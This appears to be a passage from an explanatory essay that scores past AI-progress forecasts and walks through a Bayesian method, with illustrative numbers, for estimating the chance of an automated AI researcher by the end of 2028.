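Mathematics produced the biggest surprise. Todd reports that the median researcher in AI Impacts' survey expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd gave it a 7% chance by December 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a solution to one of those problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians have not formally validated it, and doing so could take years. If the solution is correct, the survey's median was about 28 years too late. The panel's forecast looks better, because its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve such a problem by 2040, which is compatible with a success in 2026.

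### Why early scorecards favour the optimists

Errors show up sooner in forecasts that are too low than in those that are too high. If someone predicts a score of 33% by 2030 and a model reaches it in 2025, the forecast was clearly too low. If someone predicts 90% by 2030 and progress stalls at 50%, nobody can count that as an error until 2030. Todd scored many forecasts before their deadlines, so his tally probably exaggerates how one-sided the errors will be. His own forecast that the leading AI companies' annualised revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026 may yet prove too high.

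The misses are also related, because scores in programming, mathematics and METR's tasks all rose as companies trained models on problems with checkable answers. A forecaster who underestimated the effect of this training would have been wrong on every test it affected, so ten missed benchmarks are much weaker evidence of general pessimism than ten unrelated mistakes would be.

### How the bolder forecasts have done

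When the *AI 2027* authors first graded their scenario, they estimated that events were moving at 65% of its predicted pace, so a year of the scenario would take about 18 months. The revised estimate is 75%, or 16 months. That is a good result for such an aggressive scenario, but the authors graded themselves, and the predictions they graded come from the early part of the story, before AI takes over research.

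Individual measures can also differ from the average. Todd notes that in the scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Based on METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up research, Lifland and colleagues put the real world five months ahead of the scenario. Quoting only the 75% or only the five months is misleading.

Todd found that company leaders were too optimistic, but only slightly. His rule of thumb is that events they predicted within six months took between six and 18 months. By that rule, OpenAI would meet its target of March 2028, which it announced in autumn 2025, between that month and about the start of 2033. But Todd derived the rule from 18 months of short-term predictions, and it may not apply to a prediction several years ahead.

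METR's assessment made earlier forecasts of acceleration in 2026 look too low, including those of Greenblatt, the AI Futures Project and METR's own team. But Greenblatt's forecast could still be correct if the overall acceleration was 1.3, the low end of METR's range. If AI caused 80% of that acceleration, its contribution was a factor of 1.24, which is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Mowshowitz says Greenblatt expected.

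Greenblatt's views show how quickly a careful forecaster can change direction. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his probability of full research automation before 2028 because progress in 2025 had not been unusually fast. He thought most routes to automation that early would need a large breakthrough. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, also from Redwood Research, then described a series of new models that had exceeded his expectations on software tasks. Both changes were reasonable responses to new models, but the second concerned tasks that are easy to check.

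On January 14, 2026, Cotra predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% range of 15 to 40 hours. METR's suite cannot reliably measure horizons that long, so it may never be possible to score this forecast or the guess of over 100 hours that replaced it a month later. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she still kept her chance of fully automated AI research in 2026 at about 10%, because such research also needs judgement and creativity. With a few weeks of the year left, it had not happened, which is consistent with a 10% forecast but also with a forecast of 1% or 30%.

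### What the sceptics got right and wrong

The clearest failure in Todd's review is Gary Marcus's dismissal of a prediction by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. In July 2025 Schmidt predicted rapid progress in mathematics, which Marcus called "pure fantasy". By October 2026, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of open problems. Even if the Navier–Stokes proof fails, Schmidt's prediction was much closer to what happened than Marcus's dismissal.

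Predictions of little economic change have been more accurate. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by 2026, and he finds that none has appeared. AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, only slightly more than the 4% panelists had predicted.

Many of the same people predicted test scores that were far too low but were roughly right about the economy. Anyone who had responded to the benchmark misses by predicting equally early effects on jobs would have made their forecast worse. AI research includes plenty of work that resembles a benchmark, such as speeding up code, but also choices that take months to judge. The misses are a good reason to expect the benchmark-like work to be automated sooner than the panel predicts, but a much weaker reason to expect the same for choices that take months to judge.

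The institute plans to identify the panelists who were most accurate on questions like the LiveCodeBench one and look at their views on other subjects. If they also expect early automation, their record will deserve some weight. It would deserve more if the institute scored them on questions closer to AI research, such as how many of an agent's research proposals a company will adopt in its next model.

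## How to weigh the competing forecasts

Someone who has to plan around these forecasts needs one probability for one event. Averaging the AI Futures Project's 2027 with the expert panel's 2050 does not provide it, because the two dates refer to different milestones and depend on different conditions. A forecaster can make them comparable in seven steps:

1. Restate each forecast for the same milestone and date.
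2. Remove its conditions.
3. Find the evidence that several forecasts share.
4. Discount for the forecasters' interests and records.
5. Update on each separate piece of evidence.
6. Combine the results.
7. Name in advance what would change the answer.

The example below uses illustrative probabilities to forecast whether there will be an automated AI researcher by the end of 2028. Readers who disagree with a probability can replace it and see how much the forecast changes.

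### One milestone, without conditions

A forecast for one milestone can limit the forecast for another. An automated AI researcher has to write its own code, so it can't arrive before an automated coder, and the probability that it arrives by a given date can't be higher than the coder's. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that Kokotajlo's median for the coder was mid-2028, so he could hardly have put the chance of an automated researcher by the end of that year much above 50%.

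AGI, as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it, presumably includes the ability to do AI research, so the chance of automated AI research by 2028 should be at least the panel's chance of AGI by then. That minimum is very low, since the panel's answers imply only a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, so it barely narrows the estimate. OpenAI's target of March 2028 doesn't narrow it either, because it comes without a probability.

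The AI Futures Project's superhuman AI researcher is the closest match. In August Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance before 2029, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. To remove that condition, a forecaster needs two more numbers:

chance = (chance of no slowdown × chance of the milestone without one) + (chance of a slowdown × chance of the milestone with one)

Suppose a slowdown would cut the chance of the milestone from 50% to 25%. If the chance of a slowdown is 20%, Kokotajlo's forecast falls to 45% (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.25). If the chance of a slowdown is 40%, the forecast falls to 40%.

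The chance of a slowdown depends on people who disagree about whether there should be one. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it. The chance also depends on the forecasts themselves. Lifland and colleagues, for example, use their 2027 date to argue for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If alarming forecasts make a pause more likely, the overall chance of automating AI research by a given date rises by less than the chance conditional on no slowdown.

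Clark's forecast needs a different correction. He gave a 60% chance that a system that could plausibly build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. If only two-thirds of the systems that seemed able to do this could really do all of a company's research, his 60% would become 40%.

### Counting METR's report once

Lifland and colleagues name METR's report on Anthropic as the single biggest reason for their new dates, Cotra bases her extrapolation on it, and Mother Jones calls it the most influential new evidence behind the recent alarm. These November forecasts all rely on the same measurement, so comparing them can reveal mistakes in reasoning but can't make the measurement more accurate.

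Some of the forecasters and their critics also share a model. Cotra thanks Greenblatt for help with her modelling. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) disputes the share of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI, but he too uses one of Greenblatt's equations. If that equation is badly wrong, both sides need to redo their calculations.

Naam's figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* are a better check on METR's result than another reading of it, because they come from OpenAI and Google and use hardly any Anthropic data.

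The simplest way to avoid double counting is to start from forecasts made before November 5 and update them once for METR's result. People who had already updated on Anthropic's statements about its own pace, as Mowshowitz had, should update less in November because their forecasts already reflected part of the same information.

### How far METR's result should move a forecast

The result has three broad explanations. Under hypothesis A, AI is speeding up AI research and the acceleration compounds. Under hypothesis B, progress sped up once and will continue at the new pace or fade. Under hypothesis C, the acceleration is mostly an artefact of measurement.

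Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the chance of seeing the result if that hypothesis is true. Dividing each product by the sum of the products (0.345 here) gives the new probabilities.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of METR's result | Product | New probability | Chance of the milestone by end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: compounding acceleration | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.120 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
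| B: one-off speed-up | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.150 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| C: mostly an artefact | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

The forecast is the average of the milestone's chance under each hypothesis, weighted by the probability of that hypothesis. This gives about 30% before METR's report and 42% after it.

Nearly all of the increase comes from C becoming less likely. The result is almost as probable under B as under A, so it is good evidence that Anthropic sped up but poor evidence that the speed-up compounds.

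Counting the report three times, once for each forecaster who cites it, would raise the forecast by 11 points, to 53%, without any new evidence.

### Where interest and record enter

Doubts about METR's result belong in the third column, which gives the chance that C would have produced it. A figure of 0.15 suits someone who trusts the judgement METR's researchers reached from the internal data. A higher figure suits someone who worries more about the limits of Anthropic's index, such as its focus on easily checked tasks. Epoch AI found the 2024 speed-up in measures dominated by programming and mathematics, and it similarly cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

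METR depends on the company for access, which is another reason to choose a higher number. Mother Jones contrasts this arrangement with the much stricter independence standards for bank examiners. If the chance that C would have produced the result is 0.4, the forecast rises only from 30% to 33%. A chance of 0.4 can be right even if nobody was dishonest, because everyone can use an index in good faith and still be misled.

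Readers can use a forecaster's record to adjust the forecaster's new dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate that real progress has run at about 75% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*. If their group's new date is December 2027, about 13 months away, and progress again runs at 75% of the expected pace, the milestone arrives in April 2028. At their earlier estimate of 65%, it arrives in July 2028. Their past optimism is therefore a reason to doubt the 2027 date, but correcting for that alone still puts the milestone in 2028. The correction is crude because a group that has just changed its model may not repeat its old error.

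Tadepalli's objection concerns the difference between A and B. He argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. With this included, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. In Greenblatt's equation, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain (measured in logarithms), and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration, but they don't determine AI's share.

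These arguments make METR's result more probable under B, but raising that probability from 0.5 to 0.7 only lowers the forecast from 42% to 41%, because the chance of the milestone under B is not far from the average. The arguments matter more for what B implies about 2028. If the faster pace lasts only while a company can keep multiplying its spending on chips, the chance of the milestone under B might be 0.2 instead of 0.35, which would lower the forecast to 35%.

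### Updating on two rejected papers

The shadow evaluations provide separate evidence, because they tested agents on open-ended questions instead of measuring an index. Suppose agents' papers deserve acceptance either 5% or 50% of the time. The chance of two rejections is 0.95², or about 0.90, at the 5% rate and 0.5², or 0.25, at the 50% rate. Two rejections therefore favour the lower rate by a likelihood ratio of 3.6.

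The ratio of 3.6 compares two claims about the agents of mid-2026, and those agents could have been poor researchers whether or not their successors take over AI research in 2028. A forecaster therefore has to estimate how strongly the agents' ability in 2026 is connected to the milestone. Dividing the odds of the milestone by the full 3.6, which would cut the forecast from 42% to 17%, would be a mistake.

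Suppose that if the milestone arrives by the end of 2028, there is a 30% chance that agents were already at the 50% level in mid-2026, and that if it doesn't, the chance is 10%. The chance of two rejections is then:

if the milestone arrives: 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.90 ≈ 0.71

if it does not: 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.90 ≈ 0.84

The likelihood ratio against the milestone is only about 1.2, which lowers the forecast from 42% to 38%. Sceptics who treat the two rejections as strong evidence about 2028 leave out this connection.

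The short horizons in Naam's data on real work should also lower the forecast, but by less than they would alone. The two papers also show agents of 2026 struggling with messy work, so a forecaster who has already taken the papers into account has less to learn from Naam's data.

### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

The table takes other people's forecasts from before METR's report and multiplies the odds of each by 1.7, the factor by which METR's result raised the odds in the worked example. It doesn't adjust for the two rejected papers, because Kokotajlo made his August forecast after that study came out and may already have allowed for it.

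| Forecast | As published | Restated | After METR's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 50% before 2029 without a deliberate slowdown | 45% | 58% |
| Clark, May 2026 | 60% by the end of 2028 | 40% | 53% |
| Substack reply to Clark | Below 10% | 10% | 16% |
| Worked example | None | 30% | 42% |

The most obvious way to combine the probabilities in the last column is to average them, which gives 42%. The main alternative is to average the log-odds, which means converting each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), taking the geometric mean of the odds and converting the result back to a probability. That gives 41%, so the choice hardly matters here.

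The choice between averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds matters a great deal when one forecaster is nearly certain. The reply to Clark puts the chance "below 10%", which could mean 9% or 1%. If it means 1%, the average of the probabilities falls to 39%, but averaging log-odds gives 27%. On the log-odds scale, the distance from 10% to 1% is greater than the distance from 50% to 10%, so one very confident sceptic or enthusiast can shift the group's average a lot.

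*Average probabilities, not log odds* considers two experts who give an event chances of 1% and 10%. Averaging their log odds gives about 3.2%, while averaging their probabilities gives 5.5%, which the essay favours. Averaging probabilities is clearly right if one of the two experts is correct and nobody can tell which, since each then deserves half the weight. The worked example uses the same rule to add up the chances under A, B and C.

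Averaging probabilities also keeps forecasts for individual years consistent with the forecast for the whole period. Suppose one forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of arriving in 2027 and 25% in 2028, while another gives 1% and 9%. Averaging the log-odds for each year gives 9% and 15%, a total of 24%. Averaging the log-odds of the forecasters' two-year totals, 75% and 10%, gives 37%. Averaging probabilities gives 42.5% either way. Anyone who averages log-odds to forecast arrival by a given date should therefore combine the forecasters' chances of arrival by that date, not their chances for each year.

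Averaging log-odds has the advantage of giving the same result whether new evidence is applied before or after the forecasts are combined. Multiplying every forecaster's odds by 1.7 and then taking the geometric mean gives the same answer as taking the geometric mean first and then multiplying. With averaged probabilities, the order changes the result by about a percentage point in this example.

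Tests on questions with known answers somewhat favour averaging the forecasts' log-odds. In two large comparisons, this method beat both the average probability and the median, although in one of them the geometric mean of the probabilities did better still. When the individual forecasts all lie between 5% and 95%, averaging log-odds and averaging probabilities give similar results. It is unclear how far these findings apply to a question about 2028 that has no close precedent, because a method's success on many short-term questions may depend on how those forecasters tended to err.

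Some researchers recommend pushing the combined forecast away from the middle, a step called extremizing. They reason that each forecaster knows something the others don't, so the group's combined knowledge supports a more confident answer than any member gives alone. For AI timelines in late 2026 this would be a poor idea, because so many forecasters are working from the same few reports.

### What past cases can add

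One source for the priors in the worked example is an outside view, which starts from how often similar things have happened instead of from the details of the present case.

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) uses several such cases to argue that the prior for an intelligence explosion should be low. In 1960, a well-known model projected that world population would become infinite by 2026 because population growth had been accelerating, but growth slowed. Pharmaceutical companies produced over 40 approved drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold, and chips kept improving at the usual rate only because companies spent vastly more on research.

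Semiconductors are the most relevant of these, because engineers used each generation of computers to help design the next. That feedback loop ran for decades without an explosion, which is a good reason to give A a low prior. If A gets 0.05, B 0.25 and C 0.70, the estimate in the worked example starts at 19%, and METR's result raises it to 29%.

But Thorstad argues against the claim that machines will become many times more intelligent than people, which is much stronger than the milestone in question. He is willing to grant, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence. An automated AI researcher could arrive through steady progress under B, so his cases bear less on the chance of the milestone than on what would happen after it.

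Earlier predictions about AI are another possible reference class. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within 20 years. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century. Both expected progress too soon, but researchers in recent surveys have underestimated progress in mathematics and programming. Because this class contains large errors in both directions, it supports a wide range of dates but gives no reason to shift that range earlier or later.

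A forecaster could also simply count the years. Researchers have worked on AI for about 70 years without producing an automated researcher. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for events that have not happened yet, gives the chance of a first success in the next n attempts after N failures:

chance = n / (N + n + 1)

With N = 70 and n = 2, the chance is about 3%. But this treats a year in the 1970s as equal to a year in which companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars. If we instead count attempts in units of research effort, and total effort to date triples each year, the next two years will contain eight times as much effort as all the years before them. The same formula then gives about 89%. Neither number deserves much trust, because the answer depends almost entirely on the choice of unit.

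Some people who expect early automation object that no past case fits, since no earlier tool could take over the researcher's own job. Drug companies that ran short of easy discoveries, for example, could not copy their best chemists a million times. This is a fair objection to using any one of these cases as a forecast, but it is not evidence for an early date. Thorstad would answer that an unprecedented claim needs more evidence than an ordinary one. If no reference class fits well, it is reasonable to start with a prior that gives real weight to both early and late dates, and to rely more on direct evidence such as METR's.

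### What would change the answer

Forecasters who say in advance which observations would change their forecast can't reinterpret them later to protect a favourite date. The worked example depends most on whether the acceleration compounds, so the most useful observation is whether Anthropic's index speeds up again in 2027.

Suppose the chance of a clear second speed-up by mid-2027 is 0.6 under A, 0.15 under B and 0.1 under C. Starting from 42%, seeing one would raise the forecast to 58%, and not seeing one would lower it to 35%. The chance of seeing one is about 30%, so the two possible forecasts, weighted by their chances, average 42%, as they should if the forecasts are consistent. For the same reason, someone who is sure their forecast will be 58% by next summer should already forecast 58% now.

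Better evidence on research judgement would matter too. If new models still choose poor experiments in a large set of shadow evaluations in 2027, the chance of the milestone should fall under both A and B, regardless of the index. If the models match human teams on the same questions, both chances should rise sharply, even if the index has slowed.

### Acting before the disagreement is settled

Some decisions don't need an agreed probability. If p is the chance that the milestone arrives early, a precaution is worth taking when:

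p × chance that the precaution works × loss it would prevent > cost of the precaution

Suppose an independent inspection scheme costs one unit, has a 50% chance of working and would prevent a loss of 40 units if it does. The scheme is worth having if p is above 5%, so someone who accepts either the 16% that METR's result implies for Clark's critic or Kokotajlo's 58% should support it. A long pause in development might cost one unit for every two it could be expected to save, in which case it is worth having only if p is above 50%. Someone who accepts 58% should then support the pause, while someone who accepts 16% should not.

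Delay can also be risky. An inspection scheme that takes 18 months to build has to be started by mid-2027 to be ready by the end of 2028. Forecasters may still not know by mid-2027 whether the acceleration compounds, so even people who think an automated researcher by 2028 is unlikely can have good reason to begin preparing now.

This argument can justify almost any precaution if people can make the possible loss as large as they like. With a loss of a million units, even a one-in-a-million chance justifies a costly precaution. The calculation should also include the harm done by a false alarm. Thorstad says that belief in an intelligence explosion has already helped move charitable giving away from global health and development, where the benefits are much better established. Governments that act on a warning about 2027 and see nothing happen may also ignore a better-founded warning in 2032.

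The choice of precaution also depends on the hypothesis. Tadepalli thinks his analysis supports rules that restrict computing power for research. Such rules make most sense if that computing power drives much of the acceleration, and would achieve less if AI labour can easily replace experiments. Requiring companies to publish how much of their research AI does, and how much computing power their experiments use, would help under any of the three hypotheses. It would also show whether 0.15 or 0.4 is the better value for C.

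Plans also have to work if automated AI research arrives late. Staff at a regulator can work at emergency pace for a year but not for ten, so a plan built entirely around 2027 could leave the regulator with exhausted staff and too little money by the time a slower acceleration produces an automated researcher.
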